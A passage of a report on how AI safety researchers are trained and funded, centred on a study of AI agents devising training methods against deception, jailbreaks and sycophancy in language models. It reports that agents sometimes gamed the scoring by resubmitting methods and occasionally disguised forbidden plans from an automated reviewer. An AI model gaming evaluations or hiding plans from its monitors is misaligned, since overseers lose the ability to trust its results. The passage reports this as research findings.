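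The greater risk is to independent evaluators and governments. They need people who understand both the technology and public institutions, and a lab can't easily teach how those institutions work. According to MATS Research, many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how officials make policy. Employers wanted future policy staff to learn this by working in a congressional office, an agency or a think tank. A lab fellowship could do harm by drawing such people away, even if every project it funds is good.

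Safety research that is independent of the labs can still depend on a large funder. Zurek thinks Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, probably provides well over half of all philanthropic money for AI safety. A subject that neither the labs nor Coefficient Giving wants to support may have few other sources of funding.

### Automated researchers

Everything so far assumes that people do the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how far AI agents can do it instead. Chen Yueh-Han, the lead researcher, did the work as an Anthropic fellow.

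The study covers ten known faults in language models, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with users who are wrong). For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small open model. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about half an hour on one processor and posted the score for the other four to see. A run lasted up to 48 hours.

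The agents had three to five benchmarks, or standard tests, for each fault. Chen and colleagues scored a method on each one by the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline is the model's score before training, and 1 is a perfect score. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if even one benchmark fails to improve. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. They also kept one benchmark for each fault hidden from the agents. A model trained with the leading method scored better than the original on all ten hidden benchmarks.

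For comparison, 28 safety researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They averaged two and a half years in the field, and each had published on at least one of the faults. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven faults, and Chen and colleagues carried out the ideas. For all seven faults, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

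An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Running five agents for 6.4 hours would therefore cost about $128, plus the cost of the processors, compared with $1,200 for one researcher working eight hours.

The contest was uneven, and Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. The humans had one attempt and couldn't run any experiments, while the agents could run experiments and learn from each result. The agents also tested roughly 150 methods for each fault, against about four human ideas. If the quality of every idea were drawn independently from the same bell curve, the best of 150 would on average beat the best of four by about 1.6 standard deviations. Some of the agents' lead may come from the number of attempts rather than the quality of their ideas. This hardly matters to a lab that only wants a method that works, since no human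 team could run 150 experiments in two days for that price.

In a comparison more relevant to mentoring, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two sets did about equally well, but the agents in both had read the same human research and relied on it heavily. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on an approach that people had published in 2023. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from one sycophancy run, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap instead of 29.4%. Although this was a single run, it suggests that the agents were good at developing existing ideas but still needed people to supply them.

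In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After training on the best of this data, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults. The version that Anthropic released, after its full alignment training, scored 72%. The result doesn't show that one agent can replace Anthropic's alignment staff, because the early version already had some alignment training and the audit covered only those ten faults.

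Chen and colleagues also confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, but in a few it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the automated reviewer. None of the methods in the main results came from cheating.

Anthropic's blog gives the study a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's narrower title is more accurate, because the study covered only faults that researchers already knew how to measure. Many questions in alignment have no clear test of success, as Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They warn that an automated programme could produce convincing research with a serious error that neither people nor other agents notice, even if the agents weren't trying to sabotage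 anything. Developers would then trust a model they shouldn't.

### What is left for juniors

In two days, Chen's agents did much of what a typical fellow does in a few months. At the mid-2026 rate, one week's stipend for an Anthropic fellow would pay for about 960 hours of agent work. A mentor who cares only about results may soon prefer the agents for any question with a good benchmark.

*Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, a 2024 report by MATS, found that labs wanted experienced "Iterators", people who run experiments on an existing agenda, to work through their backlog. They still do, but the organisations Teichman interviewed expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for technical work and more people with the judgement to choose problems and direct AI systems. They had also found that senior engineers get more out of AI tools, because juniors often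 accept badly designed code that someone later has to rewrite. The hiring forecasts come from people who are busy hiring, and MATS has not formally checked how accurate its 2024 report was.

If employers stop hiring junior researchers, they will save supervisors' time now but have fewer senior ones later. Researchers presumably develop judgement partly by running experiments that fail, so a trainee who only reads an agent's reports may not learn when to distrust them. Programmes may have to keep some slow, hands-on work to teach trainees, even when an agent could do it for a few dollars.

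Automation also makes some research more valuable. Chen's agents needed several good benchmarks for each fault, and when they had only one, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. Someone has to notice new faults and build tests for them. Anthropic's fellows helped to create Petri, the auditing tool that Chen and colleagues used to check the agents' methods. Such projects suit trainees because the results are useful to both human and automated researchers. A fellow who works on one may add more safety research than a fellow who makes another attempt to improve a score on an existing benchmark.

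Automation still risks helping capabilities research. Chen and colleagues have published their code, and a system that searches for training methods to raise safety scores could presumably do the same for other scores.

### Routes outside the labs

The main long-standing alternative is a funded PhD. In 2019 Open Philanthropy committed about $2.3 million over five years to eight doctoral students in machine learning, chosen from more than 175 applicants. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship* records a further $1.3 million for five students in 2021, from more than 397 applicants. The table compares these grants with two short fellowships. The amounts for the short fellowships include the stipend and compute but exclude mentors, administration and, at MATS, housing, meals and travel.

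| Route | Length | Cost per person | Cost per year of full-time work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Phil AI Fellowship, 2019 | 5 years | About $291,000 | About $58,000 |
| Open Phil AI Fellowship, 2021 | 5 years | $260,000 | $52,000 |
| Anthropic Fellows, mid-2026 | 4 months | About $127,000 | About $380,000 |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | About $30,000 | About $156,000 |

A PhD costs more than twice as much per person as an Anthropic fellowship, but less than a sixth as much per year. Part of the yearly difference comes from the fellows' large compute budgets. The short programmes also look faster than they are because they choose people who already have strong technical skills and, in some cases, a doctorate. Someone starting from a bachelor's degree may need years of other training or work before four months at Anthropic is enough training.

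A doctorate has two other advantages if supervisors are scarce. Professors do the supervising, so the student takes little time from the few senior people at safety organisations. After five years, the graduate is also more likely to be able to work independently, as employers want. But someone who started a PhD in autumn 2026 would finish in about 2031, by which time employers expect to need quite different skills.

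PhD funding doesn't guarantee safety research. Open Philanthropy gave its fellows a broad mandate to decide which work was most valuable. In the 2019 class, Smitha Milli worked on systems that learn what people want even when they behave irrationally, while Aidan Gomez worked on scaling neural networks towards trillions of parameters. Several members of the class had already started their doctorates, so funding them gave existing researchers more freedom to choose a subject rather than adding new researchers.

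Government institutes offer a more direct route for people who are already qualified. The 2025 tally lists about 50 technical researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, more than at any single lab, though its figures for the labs look low. Institute researchers can study the labs' models without working for the labs. They earn a salary from the start, but the cost of turning a newcomer into a productive researcher there does not seem to be public. Some government posts also require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a degree in law or policy.

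Policy work can be quicker to enter than technical research. Barnes's respondents thought one to three years of general policy experience was plenty, and for many non-technical jobs a short course or fellowship could teach the AI knowledge needed. BlueDot's free introductory course takes 30 hours. An official who knows how a ministry works could therefore become useful in AI policy within months, at almost no cost to a funder and without taking a training place from anyone who wants to do technical research.
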